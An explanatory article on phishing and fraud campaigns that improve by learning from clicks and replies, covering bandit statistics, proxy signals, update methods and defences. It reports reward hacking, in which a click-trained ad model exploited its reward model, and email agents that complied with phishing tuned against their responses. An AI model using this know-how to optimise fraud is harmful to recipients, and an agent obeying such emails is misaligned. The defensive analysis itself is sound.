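# Attack loops that learn from outcomes, and the defences against them

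## What a self-improving attack loop is

An attack loop is a cycle of making an attempt, observing the outcome and using it to adjust the next attempt. In online fraud, each attempt is an email, text or chat reply that tries to persuade someone to click a link, hand over a password or send money. Fraudsters have always noticed what works, but acting on it has become much easier because a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write new text) can produce a new version of a message in seconds, and other software can count the results.

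Most of the research on such messages concerns phishing. The *phishing* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives several definitions, including "tricking individuals into disclosing sensitive personal information through deceptive computer-based means". People also use the word more loosely for fraudulent messages that ask directly for a payment.

Suppose an attacker runs a phishing campaign in two rounds. The attacker gives a language model a prompt and gets back two message templates, one about an unpaid invoice and the other about a missed parcel. Software fills in details such as the recipient's name, and the attacker sends each template to 1,000 people. Spam filters stop some of the messages, but the attacker can't see which. Each link contains a code unique to its recipient, so the attacker's server can count who clicks. 27 people click the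 invoice link and 20 click the parcel link, so the click-through rates, as shares of messages sent, are 2.7% and 2.0%.

For the second round, the attacker drops the parcel message, gives the model the invoice message and its result, and asks for variations. The attacker sends another 2,000 messages and 70 people click, which is 3.5%. The improvement could be luck, since a gap of seven clicks in the first round is weak evidence. The recipients and filters are the same as before, and only the messages have changed in response to the first round's clicks.

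### The four parts

The campaign has a generator (the model and its prompt) that produces messages, a way to deliver them, an observed outcome, and an update that changes the generator based on that outcome. The observed outcome gives the attacker outcome feedback, which is any signal of whether an attempt worked, such as delivery, a click, a reply or a payment.

Let $s_t$ be everything that shapes the messages in round $t$, including the prompt, the templates and the model. The generator produces messages $m_t$ from $s_t$, and filters and recipients respond with outcomes $y_t$. The update then sets $s_{t+1} = U(s_t, m_t, y_t)$. Ordinary automated phishing has no update, so $s_{t+1} = s_t$ however many messages go out.

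A campaign that Microsoft disclosed in September 2026 fits the ordinary pattern. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026), criminals sent over a million scam emails in three days, posing as the chief executives of the firms they targeted and asking accounts staff to pay for a supposed software subscription. The evidence suggests they used generative AI to create the templates, and they filled in the names of real executives. The campaign was heavily automated, and the criminals presumably found out which firms paid, but Microsoft describes no step at which they used those results to change later emails.

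A person can make the update by hand. In 2025 TechRadar described SpamGPT, a criminal kit that sends test messages, shows its operator whether they reached the inbox or the spam folder, and provides campaign statistics. An operator who uses these results to rewrite the message completes the loop, though software does this faster.

The outcome that feeds the update is often a proxy, an easily observed event used in place of the rarer one the attacker wants. Clicks are the usual choice. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains the same choice in advertising, where purchases are the true goal but are so sparse that the purchase rate is a far noisier measure than the click-through rate. A loop that learns from clicks produces messages that get more clicks, but it steals more passwords only to the extent that the two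 are correlated. Defenders who run simulated attacks on their own staff face the same problem. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports an analysis of 2.47 million such simulations, which supports measuring leaked credentials and reports to the security team as well as clicks.

### Personalisation, simulated critics and self-improving AI

Personalisation uses facts about the target, whereas an attack loop uses the results of earlier attempts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation without a loop on about 7,700 participants in a university's phishing awareness training. Software searched the web for each participant's email address, and language models used what it found to write a profile and then a matching email. The software did not use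 the results of earlier emails to write later ones. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, automatically personalised ones from 10.0%, and emails personalised by humans from 24.2%. The automatic version cost about $0.03 per email.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of personalisation and of learning from outcomes separately, in experiments where language models tried to shift the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults. Giving the model information about the person added 0.43 percentage points to the average shift. The researchers also used the outcomes of 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how well a new text will do. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. This added 2.32 points on open-source models but only 0.63 on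 commercial ones, where the two effects are too close to rank. Shifting a political opinion is also very different from getting someone to reveal a password, and the results of Czybik and colleagues suggest that personalisation matters considerably more in phishing. A loop could also combine the two by learning which personal facts are worth mentioning.

A writer-and-critic arrangement looks even more like an attack loop. One model drafts a message, another scores or criticises it, and the writer tries again. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki, 2025) ran 30 such rounds. A model playing the victim rated, from 1 to 10, how likely it was to click, and high-scoring strategies were the most likely to be kept for the next round or used to create new ones. The median strategy's score rose from about 4.6 in the first round to 7.0 in the last. But no person received any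 of these messages, and the researchers call the effect on real people uncertain. The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, also played both attacker and victim, so part of the rise may come from text that suits the way that model scores.

Feedback of this sort is simulated, unlike a click from a real recipient. It is fast and takes few resources, and defenders never see the attempts that produce it. How much an attacker can learn from it about people depends on how closely the simulation resembles them. Defenders can use a similar arrangement. *Prompt Engineering for Detecting Phishing* (Young, Larson and Thornton) pairs a model that writes phishing and legitimate emails with a model that classifies them and explains its verdict, then uses an optimiser to improve the classifier by rewriting its prompt.

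In an attack loop, "self-improving" means getting better at succeeding with a particular kind of message. It doesn't require an AI system that raises its own general abilities, for instance by helping to build its successor. The model can stay exactly as its developer released it while a few lines of its prompt change between rounds. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) uses "self-improve" in this sense, for a research tool that can revise its prompts and templates based on past results. Some updates do retrain the model, but the training target is still success with that kind of message.

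### Four cases

The definition gives these answers on four cases that are easy to mix up:

| Case | Observed outcome | Update | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template sent to a million people | Perhaps payments | None | Not a loop |
| A human marketer comparing two subject lines | Opens or clicks by real readers | The marketer keeps the better line and writes the next one from it | A loop, run by hand and for an honest purpose |
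| A model revising against a simulated judge | A score from another model | The model rewrites to raise the score | A rehearsal: nothing reaches a target |
| A system revising after real clicks | Clicks by real recipients | Software changes the prompt, template or model | A full loop |

The table includes the marketer because the logic of the loop is old and mostly harmless. Jiang and colleagues describe how Facebook advertisers commonly test several human-written versions of an advertisement while keeping the picture, title and audience fixed. Meta used the accumulated results to train a reward model on which versions had drawn more clicks, then used that model to train a text generator called AdLlama. This combined in one piece of software the lessons that each advertiser had previously drawn separately. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got click-through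 rates 6.7% higher than those whose generator only imitated well-made advertisements.

The clearest published example of the last row of the table also comes from advertising. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked on product titles for a large online shopping platform. A model wrote five candidate titles for each of 200,000 products, and the platform showed these alongside the human-written titles to 5% of its traffic for two weeks. The researchers then trained a model to prefer the candidates that had beaten the human title, giving more weight to wins that were large and that recurred in a parallel test, and deployed the retrained model. The original candidates had a click-through rate 0.46% lower than the human titles, in relative terms. After the update, the generated titles had a rate 1.11% higher.

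Those numbers are small, even though the team could learn from a whole platform's shoppers. They describe the feedback as delayed and noisy, since most products got few views in two weeks. The published account also covers only one cycle, although the same steps could be repeated. Still, all four parts are present and the feedback is real. A fraudster's version would differ mainly in its purpose and in how much data it could get.

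### Static defences and adaptive attackers

A static defence is a rule, model or training course that stays the same while the attacker tries again. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. Young and colleagues make the usual complaint that static detectors go out of date as attackers change tactics and are costly to retrain. But whether a defence is static depends on the attacker's speed, so a filter retrained every month is still static for someone who can make fifty attempts in an afternoon.

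A query is an attempt made to learn how a defence or a person responds. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated test. The choice of test matters as much as the rate. *AgentPhishing* (2026) studies email agents, which are language-model programs that handle a user's mail and can act on what they read. Agents that performed strongly on existing phishing emails could still fail on emails that a program had tuned using the agents' responses. Some did not detect the phishing, and some complied with the malicious request. A score on existing emails therefore measures a defence only against an attacker who does not learn from the results. When the target is software, an attacker who can run a copy of the same agent can rehearse against something very close to the real target, so simulated feedback can be close to real feedback.

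Queries can also reveal the attacker. Stateful detection stores earlier queries and checks them for patterns, so fifty near-identical queries count as evidence even if each looks innocent alone.

### Feedback from a filter and feedback from a person

A phishing message has to reach the inbox and then persuade whoever opens it. The attacker learns from filter feedback whether the message arrived, and from victim feedback whether the recipient acted on it.

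Filter feedback is the easier of the two to collect. An attacker can send test messages to their own accounts, get an answer within minutes and repeat the test without alarming victims. Criminals already sell tools that do this. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a kit that tests emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they get through. An email that passes the filters may still fail to persuade people. Heiding and colleagues went through the process by hand to produce an ordinary scam email as a baseline for their study. Many email programs blocked their first choice, so they made it less suspicious until every program they tested accepted it. Only 12% of recipients clicked, against 54% for emails written by human experts. The groups had about 25 people each, so the figures are rough, but the gap is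 wide.

Victim feedback is slow and hard to interpret. Most people do nothing, which could mean that they saw through the message, never opened it or never received it. Each attempt also uses up a recipient, who may report the message to the defender, usually without the attacker knowing.

The two kinds of feedback interact, as the invented campaign shows. The attacker saw 27 clicks for the invoice and 20 for the parcel, and kept the invoice. Suppose the filters had let through 900 of the invoice messages but only 400 of the parcel ones. Clicks per message sent are the product of two rates, the share delivered and the share of delivered messages that get a click:

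$$\text{invoice: } 0.90 \times 0.03 = 0.027 \qquad \text{parcel: } 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.020$$

In these figures, people who received the parcel message were more likely to click, but the attacker discarded it. Advertising platforms avoid this mistake by dividing clicks by views. An attacker who sees only clicks can't calculate a similar rate without knowing how many messages got past the filter. A filter that hides its verdicts therefore makes the attacker's conclusions less accurate, even if it blocks no more mail than before.

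## How much successes and failures can teach

In the invented campaign, the attacker dropped the parcel message because it got 20 clicks and the invoice message got 27. Mathematicians have studied choices like this since the 1930s as the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to clinical trials and lists web advertising among its modern uses, with a click as the payoff.

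In an attack loop, the machines are $K$ templates. Template $i$ has an unknown success rate $p_i$, the chance that one message produces the outcome the attacker is counting. Each message gives one observation about one template. The attacker must split the recipients between testing templates and sending the one that looks best so far. Too little testing may leave the attacker with a poor template, while too much testing wastes recipients on templates that already look weak.

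### Regret and close rivals

Regret is the number of successes the attacker loses by not knowing the best template from the start. Let $p^*$ be the best template's success rate, $\Delta_i = p^* - p_i$ the amount by which template $i$ falls short of it, and $N_i$ the number of messages that use template $i$ among the first $n$. The expected regret is

$$R_n = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[N_i]$$

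The number of clicks an attacker loses by using an inferior template is the gap between its click rate and the best template's, multiplied by the number of messages sent with it. If the true click rates in the invented campaign were 2.7% and 2.0%, the attacker lost $1{,}000 \times 0.007 = 7$ clicks by sending the 1,000 parcel messages.

Good algorithms test less as evidence builds up. One well-known method, Upper Confidence Bound, calculates the highest success rate that is still plausible for each template and sends the template with the highest figure. A template can have the highest figure because it has done well or because it has been tested only a few times.

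No algorithm can stop testing altogether, though. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reproduce a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins about strategies that do well whatever the true rates are. Over a long campaign, any such strategy must send inferior template $i$ at least about this many times:

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)\ln n}{\Delta_i^2}$$

Halving the gap quadruples the number of messages needed, because the random error in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Slivkins (2019) proves a simpler version of this result for coins in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with 99% reliability either way, takes more than 625 tosses under any decision rule. Finding the best of $K$ such coins takes a number of tosses proportional to $K$ divided by the squared gap.

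Messages with similar success rates are hard to tell apart, but the attacker loses little by sending the wrong one. These two effects partly cancel, and in the worst case the regret from $n$ messages grows in proportion to $\sqrt{Kn}$. The average loss per message therefore falls as the campaign grows.

### How many messages a comparison takes

Statisticians have a standard formula for comparing two success rates. The number of messages needed per template is

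$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constant combines two conventions, a 5% significance level and 80% power. The 5% level means that a test wrongly finds a difference between two equally good templates one time in twenty. 80% power means that the test detects a real difference of the stated size four times in five. The numerator measures random variation, and the denominator is the squared gap.

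| Success rates | Messages per template |
|---|---|
| 12% against 54% | about 16 |
| 3% against 4% | about 5,300 |
| 3.0% against 3.2% | about 118,000 |

The first row uses the click rates that Heiding and colleagues found for an ordinary scam email and for experts' emails. Groups of about 25 people were enough to show that gap, even allowing for the formula being rough at such small numbers. In the same study, emails that a language model wrote alone drew clicks from 54% of recipients, and emails that it wrote with human help drew clicks from 56%. Telling those two rates apart would take about 9,700 people per group. The third row uses a relative improvement of 6.7%, which matches the gain from Meta's click-trained advertising model.

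An attacker can therefore spot large differences quickly but needs mass campaigns for fine tuning. Data from Upworthy, a news site that tested headlines and pictures on its readers from 2013 to 2015, suggest that differences are often small. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that each version got an average of 3,569 views and 54 clicks. By the formula, a test of that size can reliably detect an improvement on a 1.5% click rate only if the better version reaches about 2.4%. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) examined 4,305 of the site's headline tests and found that a third contained no pair of headlines with significantly different click rates, although each test usually compared about four headlines.

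Attackers don't have to meet scientific standards of proof. An attacker who simply keeps the template with more clicks will pick the better one four times in five with about an eleventh of the messages a conventional test needs. That takes roughly 480 messages per template if the true click rates are 3% and 4%, and 10,600 if they are 3.0% and 3.2%. Choosing the invoice message was reasonable by this measure. If the true rates were 2.7% and 2.0%, the better template would get more clicks about 85% of the time, although a conventional test would need 7,300 messages of each. A loop can therefore improve on average from weak evidence, though it will sometimes choose the worse template. Such mistakes become more common when the attacker tests many templates at once, because the best result is then partly due to luck.

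### Which signal to learn from

For rare outcomes, it is easier to count successes than messages. If the better template's success rate is higher by a fraction $r$, the formula reduces to

$$n \, p_1 \approx 7.84 \times \frac{2+r}{r^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the weaker template's rate. Detecting a doubling takes about 24 successes from the weaker template, and detecting a 10% improvement takes about 1,650. The speed of learning then depends on how often the chosen signal occurs. The signals closest to the attacker's goal are the rarest and usually the slowest:

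| Signal | Frequency | Usual delay | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Highest | Seconds to minutes | Lowest: only a filter has judged the message |
| Opened | High, but hard to measure | Minutes to hours | Low |
| Clicked | A few per hundred messages | Minutes to hours | Medium |
| Credentials entered | A few per thousand messages | Minutes after the click | High |
| Money paid | Lowest, and very variable | Hours to weeks | The goal itself, for most fraud |

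Attackers have long collected delivery reports. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. After each batch, the hijacked machines reported which addresses had accepted the message and gave an error code for each failure. But a mail server can accept a message and then file it as spam, so the researchers had to create their own accounts with several mail providers to see which messages reached the inbox.

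The best figures on clicks and stolen credentials come from *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020). Oest, Zhang and colleagues worked with a large financial company and recorded 4.8 million visits to phishing pages in a year. They cite earlier research that put the click rate for mass phishing at 5–8%. In their own data, at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly four to six victims per thousand messages, though the figures come from different campaigns. Detecting a doubling of the click rate from 5% takes about 430 messages per template, while detecting a doubling of the rate of stolen credentials from 0.4% takes about 5,800.

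Payments can be far rarer. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of spam* (2008) cites the Storm research, in which almost 350 million pharmacy spam emails led to 28 sales. At that rate, an operator would have needed to send about 290 million emails from each template to identify one that sold twice as well. Bank phishing evidently pays off much more often, but Oest and colleagues found that the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, so most attackers have few victims to learn from.

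Delay matters because campaigns are short. In the same data, the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and anti-phishing services detected it about nine hours after the first visit. Clicks can arrive in time for attackers to change the rest of a campaign, but a payment that takes a week can only help them improve the next one.

These figures explain why an attacker would learn from clicks, but tuning to a proxy signal can favour the less effective message. Suppose one message gets clicks from 6% of recipients, and 5% of those who click enter a password. Another gets clicks from only 4%, but 10% of them enter a password. Per thousand messages, the first gets three passwords and the second gets four, yet a loop that counts clicks keeps the first. A recipient clicks before seeing the fake login page, so the click doesn't measure whether the page is convincing.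 Jung and An found a similar difference between early and late signals in records of short videos. Models that read only the text predicted likes well on one platform, but on another, no text-only model got far from chance at predicting how long people watched.

The more templates a loop tries, the more likely it is to select one that attracts clicks for irrelevant reasons, such as curiosity. Some clicks also come from security software, which opens links to inspect them, and defenders can add false clicks.

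### Credit assignment and mixed audiences

A success shows that a whole message worked, but not which part was responsible, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose a message has six elements, such as its subject line and sending time, with two options for each. That makes 64 combinations, and sending 5,300 messages for each would take about 340,000 in total. If the elements worked independently, one set of messages could test all six, and far fewer would be needed. But the elements may interact, as when a tone that suits one story spoils another. The problem is harder in a long scam conversation, where a single payment may follow dozens of messages.

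Jung and An had to separate the appeal of a headline from the appeal of the article beneath it. Their model predicts the click rate of headline $j$ on article $i$ as

$$r_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha_i + \ell_{ij})$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the appeal of the article, $\ell_{ij}$ is the appeal of the headline, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1. Every headline on the same article shares the same $\alpha_i$, so a dull headline gets no credit for a fascinating article. The method works because Upworthy showed several headlines for each article to randomly chosen readers. An attacker who changes the message and the mailing list at the same time has no such comparison.

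Differences between audiences cause the same confusion. If the invoice message goes to accounts departments and the parcel message to students, the difference in click rates reflects the recipients as much as the messages. Random assignment fixes this, but the best template may still differ between groups, and finding a separate winner for each of ten groups takes about ten times as many messages. Variants called contextual bandits can reduce that number by using what is known about each recipient, so that results from one group inform choices for similar ones, but only if the groups really are alike.

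### When success rates drift

So far, each template's success rate has stayed fixed. In practice recipients become wary, topical stories go stale and filters change, so the rates drift. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measured drift with a variation budget $V_T$. This limits how far the rates can move in total over $T$ messages:

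$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_i \left| p_{i,t} - p_{i,t+1} \right| \le V_T$$

Regret measures how far the learner falls short of an ideal one that always knows which template is best at that moment. When success rates change over time, the worst-case regret is at least proportional to $(KV_T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, whereas with fixed rates it can be as low as about $\sqrt{KT}$.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) explains where this bound comes from. In a hypothetical campaign divided into equal stretches, one template in each stretch is slightly better than the rest, but by too little for the attacker to identify it reliably before the stretch ends. A different template is best in the next stretch, so the old results no longer help.

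The difference grows with the number of messages. With fixed rates, sending 1,000 times as many messages cuts the worst-case loss per message about 32-fold. If the rates drift by a fixed total amount, the same increase cuts it only 10-fold. If they keep drifting at a steady pace, so that $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, the worst-case loss per message never approaches zero.

Besbes and colleagues describe the attacker's dilemma as a choice between remembering and forgetting. Keeping old results reduces random error, but those results may come from a filter that has since changed. The right balance depends on how much the filter changes, which an attacker rarely knows. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proves a general lower bound on the performance lost by adapting without that knowledge.

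Defenders can also change the rates deliberately. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare this case to a rigged casino, where the owner sets each machine's payouts and may watch how the gambler plays. A gambler who chooses predictably can lose badly, but one who randomises can keep regret to about $\sqrt{2nK\ln K}$. This only limits how far the gambler falls behind someone who played the single best machine throughout. If the defender keeps changing the filter, every template may do badly when used throughout, so an attacker with low regret may still rarely succeed.

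How well drift protects people depends on how many messages the attacker sends. The fake-subscription scam that Microsoft disclosed averaged about 14,000 emails an hour. At that pace, an attacker can send enough messages to compare click rates of 3% and 4% in under an hour, though the clicks take a few more hours to come in. Comparing 3.0% with 3.2% takes about 17 hours of sending, which is most of the 21 hours that the average phishing attack lasts. An attacker who sends 1,000 messages a day would need more than a week for the first comparison and about eight months for the second.

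### What a language model knows beforehand

In the bandit model, the attacker starts with no idea which template is best and learns only from successes and failures. But a language model starts with some knowledge of persuasion and can read replies, so it might need fewer trials than the formula gives.

Prior knowledge can help in theory. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) shows that if a learner knows the best option's success rate and a minimum size for the gap to the next best, its total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long it plays. Knowing only the minimum gap isn't enough to guarantee this.

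Attackers rarely know such things exactly, so it matters how well models can guess them. Jung and An tested this on pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates. A small open model picked the headline that got more clicks 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger commercial model, was right 72.1% of the time. After training on records of real clicks, the small model reached 86.5%. Before that training, it tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, which lowered clicks.

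If guesses were also right 72% of the time in phishing, each would be as useful as sending about 230 messages per template to compare success rates of 3% and 4%. That is a substantial head start for a small attacker but means little to someone who sends a million messages. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated combining a model's predictions with a bandit algorithm on the Upworthy data. The combination got 6–7% more clicks than the bandit algorithm alone in short tests, but only 2–3% more in longer tests, where relying on the model alone did worse than experimenting. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) also reports substantial gains from prior predictions for content displayed only briefly.

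Asking the model the same question again adds little information. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports tests by a company that sells predictions about website designs. A model compared screenshots of two versions of a page and voted on which had won a real trial. Its agreement with the results was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 16 votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Choosing emails is a different task, but repetition probably adds little there too, because repeated answers draw on the same prior knowledge.

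Replies can be much more informative than clicks. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analysed a learner who must find a hidden sequence of steps. With four steps and ten options for each, the difficulty is on the order of $10^4 = 10{,}000$ if the learner hears only whether the whole sequence is right. It falls to about $10 \times 4 = 40$ if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and to about 4 if it also corrects that step. Similarly, a recipient who asks which invoice the sender means has identified a weak point in the message, whereas a missing click could have many causes.

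The result requires feedback that is informative and, on average, points towards the truth. Victims' replies often don't meet this requirement, because the people who reply aren't typical and someone who has spotted the fraud may lie.

Experiments on harmless tasks also show that learning from text can work well but has limits. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads records of its attempts and rewrites its own prompt. This took up to 35 times fewer trials than reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to earn higher scores. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares nine ways of choosing what the model reads before a rewrite. Showing it only failures gave the largest average improvement, 8.0 percentage points over five sets of tasks. Most of that came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%, while accuracy on graduate-level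 science questions fell by 3.1 points. On two of the five sets, improvements were smaller on new examples than on the examples used to select a prompt.

These researchers could score each promising prompt on 98 to 150 questions with known answers. The same number of phishing messages, at a 3% click rate, would produce three to five clicks. Reading the replies might help a language model write a better message, but checking that it beats a close rival would still take thousands of outcomes. The model can therefore shorten the search for a good template much more than it shortens the final comparison between two good ones. It may not need to search much either, since the emails that Heiding and colleagues' software wrote without human help did as well as the experts' emails. The study didn't measure whether learning from past campaigns would have improved the software's emails.

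## How outcomes change the next message

Two attackers can use the same click data differently. One sends more of the template that got more clicks, while the other retrains a language model on the results. Both update $s_t$, which is everything that shapes the messages in round $t$, but they change different parts of it and so need different amounts of data, access and money.

### Four kinds of update

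The simplest update chooses among existing templates, changing only the share of recipients who get each one, as in the bandit model. It can never do better than the best template in the set, but the gain can still be substantial. In experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave language models one of eight prompts. A basic prompt, which only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt that emphasised facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, and some prompts built on well-known persuasion techniques did worse than the basic one. Anyone who tested all eight and kept the best one would have gained over two points on the basic prompt without rewriting or training anything.

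In a second kind of update, a model rewrites the better templates after reading the successful messages, perhaps with their results or the replies they drew. This adds options that weren't in the original set. A few examples can be enough for the model to write a new version, but confirming a small improvement still takes thousands of messages.

The third kind keeps a written record of what worked for whom. Software stores who received each message and what they did, and the model reads the relevant entries before it writes the next one. The model doesn't change, but lessons can carry over from one campaign to another. However, splitting recipients into groups quickly leaves too little data on each. Suppose the attacker sorts 2,000 recipients of the invoice message by ten industries and four levels of seniority, which leaves 50 people in each group if they divide evenly. At a 3% click rate,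 the average group produces one or two clicks, and about a fifth of the groups produce none by chance alone. The model might then read that the message fails with junior hospital staff when it works on them as well as on anyone else.

Finally, the attacker can retrain the model, which changes the numbers (parameters) that determine what it writes. The attacker can train it to imitate successful messages, or train it on comparisons between better and worse ones. A common method is to train a reward model on past outcomes, then adjust the writing model until its texts score highly. The reward model can also pick the best of several finished texts on its own.

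| Update | Outcome data | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among templates | From dozens of messages per template for large differences to many thousands for small ones | No model needed | Messages spent on weaker templates |
| Rewriting the better ones | A few examples to suggest a change, often thousands of messages to confirm it | Any model that will write the text | A few requests to the model, plus testing |
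| Keeping a written record | Outcomes linked to facts about recipients, with enough in each group | A database and a model that can read from it | Collecting the facts and reading the notes each time |
| Retraining | Thousands to millions of texts or conversations with known outcomes | Downloadable parameters or a developer's training service | Data, computing time and expertise |

Attackers can also retrain a model on data from other people's messages. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project by Singh and others that used public posts on Twitter. Singh's team extracted 1.57 million pairs of tweets from a set of 180 million promotional tweets. The tweets in each pair were by the same author, posted close together and similar in meaning, but had very different numbers of likes. One model wrote explanations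 of why the more popular tweet got more likes, and the team trained a smaller model on those explanations. Likes are a weak proxy for anything a fraudster wants, but an attacker can collect them without sending messages to any victims.

How an attacker gets access to a language model also affects what defenders can see. A company that hosts a model can look for repeated requests to rewrite similar messages, but it can't see what someone does with a model they have downloaded.

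### AdLlama and training on clicks

Meta's AdLlama is the best-documented case of retraining on real clicks. Facebook has a tool that lets advertisers type in an ad, get variations from a language model and choose up to five versions to run. When Meta launched the tool in November 2023, its model had only learned to imitate well-made ads. Meta later trained AdLlama using data on what readers clicked.

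To isolate the effect of wording, Jiang and colleagues used advertisers' earlier tests of ads that differed only in their main text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had at least 2,000 views. This gave them about 7 million pairs, and they counted the version with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner.

They then trained a reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. The reward model gives text $y$, written in response to prompt $x$, a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that text $y_1$ has a higher click rate than text $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

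$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A text has a 50% probability of winning if the two scores are equal, and 73% if it leads by one point. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. The researchers also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

The better reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs. Some of the errors must come from noise in the data. If two ads have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and each gets 2,000 views, the better one gets more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better ad would often disagree with the recorded result. Jung and An's trained model reached 86.5% on headlines, but they tested it on pairs with clearly different click rates.

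Training on purchases, the advertisers' real goal, would have made the noise much worse. An ad with 2,000 views and a 3% click rate has 60 clicks. If one click in fifty led to a purchase, the ad would have about one sale, and one more customer could change which text won.

With the reward model in place, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the writing model. The aim was to maximise the average value of

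$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the one training started from. The first term rewards texts that the reward model predicts will get clicks. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different texts have moved from the reference model's. This discourages strange writing that happens to score well. The third penalises length, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two penalties.

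The penalties alone weren't enough. Training reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The writing model was exploiting mistakes in the reward model, a problem called overoptimisation or reward hacking. To decide when to stop training, the team checked the texts with a second reward model, trained on different data, and with a small number of human ratings. A criminal who trained against a reward model would face the same problem, and the surest check would be to send messages to real people and count the results.

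In a ten-week trial in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or a comparison model. The comparison model had been trained to imitate ads written by hired writers and a larger language model, and AdLlama was the same model with the click training added. The trial measured what click training adds to a model that already writes competent ads. It didn't compare AdLlama with human writers or with having no AI tool.

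The 6.7% gain in click-through rates ($p = 0.0296$) was a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, after adjusting for differences between advertisers. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Without the adjustment, dividing all clicks by all views gives 3.04% for the comparison group and 3.44% for AdLlama, which is 13% higher.

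Some of the extra clicks could have come from giving Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, rather than from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, about 20 each instead of 17, and the system shows the best-performing versions more often. The two kinds of update worked together, as retraining improved the supply of texts and selection determined which ones most people saw.

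The training was also a single round on old data. The researchers suggest feeding the results of AdLlama's ads back into training, which would let the model respond to new trends and try styles that human advertisers hadn't used. The trial doesn't show how much more rounds would add.

Few fraudsters could copy this method at its original scale. Training the writing model used about 5.5 million ad texts. At 2,000 views each, that is 11 billion views, about 10,000 times the number of emails in the fake-subscription scam that Microsoft disclosed. A fraudster might need less data to learn larger differences in how well messages work, but AdLlama's 6.7% gain came from a dataset that only a huge platform could collect.

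### Copying successes and choosing among candidates

Hackenburg and colleagues tested retraining with far less data and measured changes in opinion instead of clicks. Across three studies, the 76,977 participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a language model and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted seven turns on average. The researchers measured the model's effect by comparison with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

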